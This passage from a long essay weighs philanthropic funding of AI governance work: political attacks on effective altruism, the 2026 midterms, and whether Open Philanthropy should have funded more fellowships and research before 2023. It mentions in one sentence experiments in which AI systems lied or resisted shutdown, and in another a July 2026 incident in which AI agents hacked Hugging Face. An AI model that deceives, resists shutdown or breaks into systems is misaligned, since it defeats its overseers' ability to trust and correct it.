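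The letter also contains some of the best evidence that the RAND grants had an effect. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section requiring developers to report on the training and safety of powerful models. He claimed that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate. RAND's spokesman said RAND had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz used this evidence to attack the funder, but a funder would also want it to show that its grants had influence.

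In November, Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI had registered as a foreign agent, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. He cited a conference GovAI planned to hold in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the centre's comments on American policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) shows that he also objected to the Biden administration's cooperation with Britain and the European Union on AI.

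Such inquiries take up staff time and run up legal fees even if they find nothing, and nobody has published what these cost. People can also have to defend themselves for years. In April 2026 Ben Buchanan was still defending his 2021 move from CSET to the White House. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and that President Trump had used the same hiring law. Horizon seems to have suffered less, and many offices evidently wanted its fellows' help despite the criticism. Horizon placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, and in 2026 it recruited its largest cohort.

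### Effective altruism as a political enemy

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation, the veto of a California safety bill, and an international summit in France that had pushed safety aside (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). He acknowledged that he had not predicted "this degree of countermobilization", and wondered whether advocates had made "avoidable oversteps". In a footnote he suggested that the California bill's first version had turned some thoughtful people against regulation, and that opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging.

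Both examples are about what advocates proposed, not how Open Philanthropy distributed its grants. Berger did not discuss whether funding fellows, think tanks and researchers at the same time contributed to the backlash.

The technology industry then began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin say it aims to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

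The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned with a widely read warning and several company leaders called for ways to slow AI development. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump's allies also began a campaign against Anthropic's chief executive, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

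Activists and journalists published longer versions of this criticism. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety groups with what it called the censorship industry. It attacked RAND, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, partly because METR's head had once supported open borders. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleged that philanthropies, research groups and political committees had run a premeditated campaign. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) argued that effective altruism gave Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth.

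Officials and campaigners used these attacks to resist legislation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could lead to new laws. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts a collection of more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, all of which increased sharply just after the resignation. Many of the posts came from accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or Leading the Future. Johnston chose accounts that were already spreading these messages, so the analysis cannot show how much of the criticism was spontaneous. Johnston also writes for a publication critical of the industry, but concedes that AI safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scrutiny.

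### What the voters did

The campaign does not seem to have persuaded the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the November 2026 midterms Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a post in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) reported that pro-safety campaign groups had "won big" while the industry's had done poorly. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered.

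Hashim supports regulation, and the result should be read cautiously because Democrats won almost everywhere. Groups that backed them would have looked successful whatever voters thought of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. The industry-funded group Leading the Future had also got the result it wanted in a race earlier in the year. It spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York candidate, and he lost, although the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

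The election is therefore weak evidence that safety campaigns win votes, but better evidence that two years of attacks on effective altruism had not made AI regulation a losing cause. Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong law within months, though Trump would still have to sign it.

The safety side's new money also revives an old complaint about company influence. In 2023 critics had to trace that influence through board seats and a marriage, but Anthropic now openly backs Public First, one of the largest pro-safety groups, which helps elect the people who will regulate the company. In October the group gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

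### Would the opposition have come anyway?

Most of the backlash probably would have happened anyway. Investors and AI companies had strong reasons to resist costly rules whoever proposed them, and their spending grew as laws became more likely. Berger thought that rising economic and strategic stakes explained some of the opposition. Cruz's hostility also extended beyond Open Philanthropy. He attacked RAND for its government contracts on misinformation, and after becoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he investigated another non-profit, the Future of Privacy Forum, and objected to its use of federal grants, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

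The early bets had more effect on whom opponents attacked and what they could say than on how much opposition there was. Without the fellowship and the RAND grants, Cruz could not have listed salaries, board seats and donations that all led to one couple. These ties formed a real network, so opponents could describe them as one. A reasonable guess is that the bets caused almost none of the industry's spending and a small part of the political hostility, but much of the trouble that particular grantees faced.

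Even a small part in a backlash could matter, because a backlash can block good policies along with doubtful ones. In the earlier illustration of credit, making a doubtful policy five percentage points more likely was worth 10 units, and making a much safer one a single point more likely was worth 8. If the backlash against a grant makes the safer policy one point less likely, it cancels most of the grant's gain on the doubtful one. A funder should therefore consider a grant's political risk to everything else it supports, as well as to the grant itself.

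### What a funder can do about it

Publishing grants gives critics material. Cruz's footnotes to his RAND letter cite Open Philanthropy's own grant pages. But those pages are the best reply to anyone who claims that the funder hid its role, and a secret grant that leaks will look much worse than a published one. Berger wrote in 2025 that the funder might drop its public database, partly because the database generally left out grants that other donors made on the funder's advice. Adding those grants where the donors agree would be better than dropping the database. With each policy grant, the funder should also disclose any ties its staff or main donor have to companies the policy would affect, as Open Philanthropy did for its OpenAI grant.

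Having several donors makes a grantee's independence more believable and protects it if one of them leaves. It also takes up the grantee's time, and new donors may have worse conflicts of interest, as CSET's gift from Nvidia shows. The donors also have to make up their own minds, because a grantee whose donors all follow the same adviser still depends on one opinion. Berger reported that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 per cent of the money his organisation raised or directed in 2024. TechCongress's rule that no funder may supply more than a fifth of its budget is a useful target for an established programme, but it would have prevented CSET from starting at the size it did.

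Working through an intermediary keeps the funder out of decisions about fellows, which is valuable when the fellows work for legislators. But as Skaggs's suspicion shows, the more distance there is between donor and fellow, the more the arrangement can look like an attempt to hide the donor. The Washington Examiner reports that Horizon has also received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on wealthy people's gifts, so the accounts may not show who the original donors were. Formal separation also means little if the same people are involved on both sides, as when Matheny advised Horizon while running RAND, which hosted its fellows. An intermediary should name its large donors, have a board without such overlaps, and require fellows to tell their hosts who pays them.

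Supporting people with a wider range of views is the most demanding choice. It gives a programme allies when a different party takes power, and Horizon's placements with Republicans probably helped it after 2024. It also answers part of Raji's complaint if the range includes experts on bias and privacy. But the funder will sometimes pay for work against its own aims, and choosing people for their politics is also a kind of screening. It doesn't prevent attacks either, since the Examiner criticised Horizon while reporting that some of its fellows rejected apocalyptic arguments about AI. A funder unsure which policies are good has less reason than most to mind paying people who disagree with it, because they may notice a harmful policy before its supporters do.

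## Should funders have placed more such bets before 2023?

Even a funder that is pleased with its early grants, and can live with the political trouble they caused, may have been right not to make more of them. The claim that Open Philanthropy and its peers should have placed more such bets rests on five premises:

1. The bets they placed did good overall.
2. Further bets would have resembled them.
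3. People able to lead further projects existed.
4. The money was not worth more later.
5. Organisations need years to develop, and money cannot buy those years back.

Anyone who thinks the early caution was a mistake needs all five to be at least roughly true.

### Did the early bets do good?

The tally of Open Philanthropy's first 37 governance grants cannot settle whether funders should have placed more large bets before 2023, because most of the money went to CSET and OpenAI, and people still disagree about whether those two grants helped.

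Berger is more confident. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he says that the early AI bets "have aged really well". The main example in that interview is Redwood Research, a laboratory that the funder helped to start. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger's main AI example is MATS, which received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. Both examples support early AI funding, but neither was a bet on policy, since Redwood does technical research and MATS mostly trains people for it.

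Muehlhauser has defended the policy work more directly, listing the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among the concrete progress that people have arguably made on the worst risks from AI. If he is right, CSET's founding grant probably did good. But he investigated that grant himself, and the case for the controls is only slightly stronger than the case against them.

The view that funders should have placed more such bets is easier to defend if it means more work like GovAI's training, the Washington fellowship, the Wilson Center's courses and CLTR's advice. These have fewer ways to backfire, and they cost far less than CSET.

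### Would an eleventh grant have been as good?

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of equal size. One yields 90 units of benefit, and the other nine yield 10 between them, or about 1.1 each. The average grant yields 10 units, but this doesn't show that the funder lost 10 units by not making an eleventh.

But the marginal grant, meaning the next one the funder would have made with more money or a lower bar, is worth 10 only if it had the same one-in-ten chance of becoming another great success:

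0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 10 units.

The table shows how quickly the value falls as that chance shrinks. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that the grant does 90 units of harm.

| Chance of another great success | Value of the eleventh grant | Value with a 5% chance of great harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 2.9 | −1.7 |
| None | 1.1 | −3.4 |

If the same money would do 5 units of good elsewhere, the eleventh grant needs about a 4 per cent chance of great success to be worth making, or between 9 and 10 per cent if it might also do great harm. The funder can't judge from its record whether a new grant meets that standard, because one success in ten grants is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

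The eleventh grant would probably be worse than the first ten, because the funder ranked its options and chose the best ones first. How much worse depends on how well the funder can rank them, and Berger's letter contains evidence both for and against its ability to do so.

He wrote that many of the funder's best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", meaning so far above the minimum bar that it would have made them even with much less money. There was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, created the organisation. CSET, which Open Philanthropy built around Matheny, is one example. If great successes usually begin this way, lowering the bar in 2019 would have produced more ordinary grants but not a second CSET, which would have required staff to spend months looking for another founder.

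Berger said that MATS and several other grantees that became important "didn't start off looking that way at all". A funder that cannot recognise its future successes will sometimes reject them, so a small grant just below the funding bar may be nearly as promising as one just above it.

Both accounts can be true of different grants. Open Philanthropy could see in advance that Matheny was exceptional, and it had no reason to think another candidate of his standing was available. It had much less evidence about students, young researchers and untested training programmes, so it probably turned down some that would have done well. The loss from excessive caution was therefore probably greatest among small grants. The FTX Future Fund quickly funded many people and would have been a good test of this, but its collapse interrupted too many of the projects.

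### Were there people to lead more projects?

Muehlhauser said in 2021 that there were too few suitable people, and Berger's letter gives the same explanation for the early years. This is easy to believe for a project on CSET's scale, because few people had run an intelligence research agency, thought seriously about catastrophic risks from AI and wanted to start a think tank.

Smaller projects did have people to lead them. Zwetsloot was already at CSET, Scharre was at CNAS, and Dafoe's group in Oxford had several researchers who later became prominent. All of them later used larger sums well. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, because people who never got the money, or wasted it, are harder to name.

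Funding can also create more candidates for grants, because people look for ideas that somebody might pay for and gain experience by carrying them out. Open Philanthropy could have tested how many such people there were by inviting proposals from anyone, but Berger reported that its AI governance team launched its first request for proposals only in 2024. Before that, the team found projects mostly through people it knew or who approached it, so its impression that good projects were scarce came from an incomplete search.

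An open call has since worked well in technical research. Coefficient Giving credits a detailed request for proposals with helping to raise its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. A similar request might have attracted far fewer good proposals in 2019, when there were fewer researchers and less in the technology for them to study. The funder has paused its call for governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to seek out projects themselves.

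Funders with money to spend cannot always find good groups to support. Muehlhauser has said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for AI policy groups on the American right, but that after years of looking his team had found only a few good enough to recommend. One critic replied that the funder had helped cause this shortage. Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right donor for some advocacy of this kind, and people are less likely to start an organisation if they think the field's main donor won't support it. Muehlhauser answered that other donors had consistently been willing to fund such work.

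Somebody also has to find the candidates, question them and check their references, and grantmaking staff have been scarce throughout. In March 2026, a former member of Coefficient Giving's governance team roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. While at the funder, this person regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to examine them.

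But a shortage of staff is partly a funder's own choice. Open Philanthropy could have hired more people to work on governance, and it had reason to think they didn't need long experience. In 2015 it hired Lewis Bollard, a couple of years out of law school, to lead its grants on farm animal welfare, and worried publicly that he lacked experience. Berger now considers him one of its great successes. Open Philanthropy could also have simplified its procedures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and that staff have removed steps that caused delay. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him.

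Moving that fast would have been riskier in 2019, when staff were less sure what they wanted. Even so, the shortage of people is a better reason for having only one CSET than for waiting until 2021 to start the fellowship.

### Was the money worth more later?

A donor who waits can invest the money, learn more, and then give a larger sum to better projects, but can also wait too long. Several people have tried to calculate the best pace of giving.

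In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder that divides its money between research and influence over how companies and governments develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, savings earn a return, each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before, and influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. They concluded that funders should be spending at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 per cent.

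The paper gave this warning in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. But it has two weaknesses as an argument for more policy grants. It relied on the wealth of FTX's founders, which vanished within weeks. More importantly, its model assumes that influence always improves the chances of a good outcome, so it leaves out sign uncertainty, the problem that held Open Philanthropy back.

Other assumptions lead to slower spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which donors pay only for safety research. In that model, the best spending rate stayed below 5 per cent a year even when AGI was likely to arrive soon. The paper's author warned that the model was certainly wrong, though perhaps useful. Both calculations imply that a funder expecting AGI within a few decades should not save all its money, but neither can show that a particular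 think tank or fellowship should have received money in 2019.

Changes in funders' finances after 2021 give some support to waiting. By Berger's estimate, the collapse of FTX more than doubled the value of the next dollar donated. Open Philanthropy's assets had halved, but later recovered half the loss. A dollar saved in 2021 that followed the same path would have shrunk to about 75 cents. If each remaining cent did twice as much good, those 75 cents would still have done 50% more good than a dollar given in 2021.

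That gain came from a fraud almost nobody foresaw, so it was luck rather than a reason to have waited. Waiting also makes sense only if a later grant could do the same work as an earlier one, and a grant in 2024 could not have put trained people in government offices in 2023.

Waiting may look worse over a longer period. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that if donors gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to about $40 billion annually. The listings may create less than estimated, and most of the money might go to other causes. But if even a small share goes to AI safety, the field will have far more money than it did in 2019, and a dollar saved since then will matter less.

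Waiting did bring some knowledge. In 2023 Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed, and that he tentatively thought certain policies would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. This gain in strategic clarity came just as governments began asking for advice. It is a good reason to have delayed funding the promotion of particular laws, but also a reason to have funded training and research earlier, because a funder that knows what it wants needs capable people to carry it out.

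### What the funder now says about its pace

Berger admitted in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research, about $50 million the year before, had been "too slow". It had struggled to hire senior staff and had been disappointed with its earlier technical grants. As AI improved, researchers could test ideas that had once been speculative, and he thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to recognise that this work had become more valuable. He added that it had probably been too slow to hire people for information security, such as preventing the theft of AI models, despite recognising its importance early.

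He did not say the same about governance. He called the year's progress on policy disappointing, but attributed this to weaker political interest and stronger opposition and did not suggest that larger grants would have helped. He may also have thought the governance budget was wrong, but his admission doesn't cover CSET or GovAI. It also wasn't mainly about the years before 2023, since part of his reason was that better AI had made the research more productive.

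Coefficient Giving has since increased its funding rapidly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million. At that rate, it would take nine days to commit as much as it gave CSET in total. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Six months earlier, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

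Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for giving money sooner. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The second is that it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use the new money well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it argued that money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

The argument about preparation would also have applied in 2022. Open Philanthropy then expected the FTX Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, so it already had a reason to build organisations that could absorb a large influx of money. The argument about urgency was weaker, because fewer experts expected transformative AI so soon. The list of what the money is for also does not include policy advocacy, and its biggest items are research projects that would have been impossible, or much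 less useful, with the AI systems of 2019.

Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, has expressed regret about a delay that sounds closer to the early caution on AI policy. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalled that the organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible area to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it chose to wait for more data. Lead does irreversible damage to children, and she said of the delay, "those are years we can't get back". She concluded that a funder can act despite uncertainty.

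The comparison with AI policy holds only partly. Open Philanthropy did not know how much it could achieve on lead, or which projects would work, but nobody thought that reducing children's exposure might harm them. In AI policy, it could not tell whether tighter regulation or slower progress would make a catastrophe less likely. Backing the wrong AI law could therefore have made the problem worse, whereas the risk of acting on lead too early was wasted money. Tuna's lesson does apply to early AI policy bets where it was reasonably clear that success would help, such as teaching congressional staff how machine learning works.

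### Years that money cannot buy back

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, identifies three kinds of work that benefit from an early start. The first is work that sets the direction of a field, which is easier to change at the beginning. The second is work that makes the field grow, because growth builds on itself. The third is work that has to happen in sequence, because hiring twice as many people later does not halve the time it takes. However, people see a danger less clearly when it is far away, which Ord calls nearsightedness, so early work aimed at a specific threat may turn out to be misdirected.

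The record fits this fairly well. CSET's early view that computing power was becoming a less important constraint on AI is an example of nearsightedness. GovAI's fellowship shows how growth builds on itself, because experienced graduates can help supervise newcomers. If GovAI had been two years further along the same path, it would have trained 36 fellows in 2022 instead of 12, and about 60 more in total by the end of 2022. This assumes it could have found enough good applicants and supervisors before ChatGPT made the subject popular. It would also have had to leave Oxford sooner.

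Later spending can make up for some of the lost time, but even a rich institution can recruit experts quickly only if someone has already trained them. In 2023 the British government went from promising £100 million to running an AI Safety Institute in about seven months. It did so partly by hiring people such as Leung, who had spent years on the subject, some of them in jobs funded by philanthropists.

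Forecasts also affect which slow work deserves an early start. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would probably be slow and matters more if transformative AI is further off. A funder that expects AI soon may be tempted to postpone such work, but Forethought warns that postponing it can do harm, because if AI arrives later, people will wish they had started.

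This is the best supported of the five premises, at least for people and trust. It is weaker for research papers, because a good analyst can often write a missing paper a year later.

### Were the missing bets in advocacy?

Some critics think the early funders chose the wrong kind of project. One is Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that drafted AI legislation and promoted it in Congress. In a 2025 series of posts, summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that good ideas do not spread or become law by themselves. From public job titles, he counted about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States but only 56 advocates.

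Green-Lowe compared this to building houses. One surveyor helps a crew of a thousand, but a project with one carpenter and five surveyors needs another carpenter. Similarly, a policy paper is useful mainly if someone takes it to legislators. He estimated that the average congressional staff member could spend only 20 or 30 minutes a year thinking about AI.

He also suggested why funders might have overlooked advocates. The people who choose AI safety grants come mostly from research and the effective altruism movement, and he found that hardly any had worked as grantmakers at traditional foundations. These grantmakers did not score most governance applications against written criteria, so they may have preferred the kind of work they understood best. He complained that he never learned how many bills or meetings his group was supposed to deliver for $2 million.

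*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations discussion on AI mentioned an AI takeover, and that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Its author complains that funders treat repetition as redundant, when repetition is how people become convinced.

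Green-Lowe had a personal stake, since most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group. His count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he left government employees out of both columns, including Horizon fellows in federal agencies and GovAI researchers who became officials. Research may reach a decision through these people without a professional advocate.

Muehlhauser thinks that most concrete progress came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include the export controls, the network of government AI safety institutes, the European code of practice and the safety policies that AI companies adopted. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is only a small part of the work. The histories of CSET and GovAI partly support him, since their people helped with several of these measures. But he led the programme that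 paid many of them, and outsiders can't easily check work done behind the scenes. He also agrees with his critics that lack of political will is now the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

There is much less disagreement about what funders should have done in 2019 than about what they should do in 2025. Green-Lowe, who argues for moving money to advocacy "now", accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but says the field has now done most of that research. His argument also depends on evidence that built up after 2019, including experiments in which AI systems lied or resisted shutdown. Before 2023, Open Philanthropy had no list of laws that it was confident would help. The earlier example of acting or waiting suggests that, in that situation, funding capacity that can be redirected later is a better bet than paying people to promote a particular policy.

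Even then, funders could have supported a milder kind of advocacy by paying people to explain to politicians, repeatedly and in plain language, why advanced AI might be dangerous and hard to test, without asking for a particular law. Open Philanthropy already considered wider awareness of those difficulties a good goal. It funded the Wilson Center's seminars for that purpose, but until 2024 it left Tallinn and other donors to fund CLTR, which did similar work with British ministers and officials. More groups of this kind would have cost little, and they would have had several years to learn how to talk to politicians before ChatGPT was released. But they would also have drawn attention to AI earlier, a risk Open Philanthropy took seriously.

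### What shorter forecasts change

Funders' early caution looks worse if AGI is expected sooner, because they then have less time to use what they learn by waiting. In Cook and Corlouer's model, if making AGI safe is moderately difficult, the best rate of spending this decade is about 10 per cent of capital a year when AGI is likely around 2050, 12 per cent when it is likely around 2040, and 30 per cent when it is likely around 2030.

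Judging a 2019 decision by 2026 forecasts would be unfair. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. This estimate seemed bold then, but by 2025 it looked accurate or even too cautious. Some of the organisation's leaders had not fully accepted it. Berger wrote in his letter that in each of the last few years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and that people with shorter timelines had been much more accurate than he was. Tuna said she had been glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but had not felt as much urgency as they did.

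Nobody in 2019 could have known that a chatbot would get politicians' attention at the end of 2022, that FTX would become a major donor and then disappear, or that CSET's most important subject would be chip exports. Criticism that relies on any of these is hindsight, and so is the claim that Open Philanthropy should have backed the licensing or testing laws discussed in 2023.

But funders had reason to train more people even without hindsight. A 10 per cent chance of something as large as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years was enough to justify preparing for it, and Open Philanthropy said so at the time. It also knew that experts take years to train. Muehlhauser thought the crucial period might begin as early as 2025, and political attention could easily come before the technology did. Preparing for a start that early meant building up training programmes by about 2020, even if a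 later start was more likely.

Two more Washington cohorts would have cost about $5.7 million at the price of the first. Bringing GovAI to its 2024 size two years sooner would have cost roughly another $10 million, based on its 2023 and 2024 spending. Together, for less than a third of CSET's founding grant, these would have funded about 30 more Washington fellows and 60 more GovAI fellows by the end of 2022. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and others would have left it. Even so, a funder could have seen in 2019 that this was a good bet without knowing which laws it would later want.
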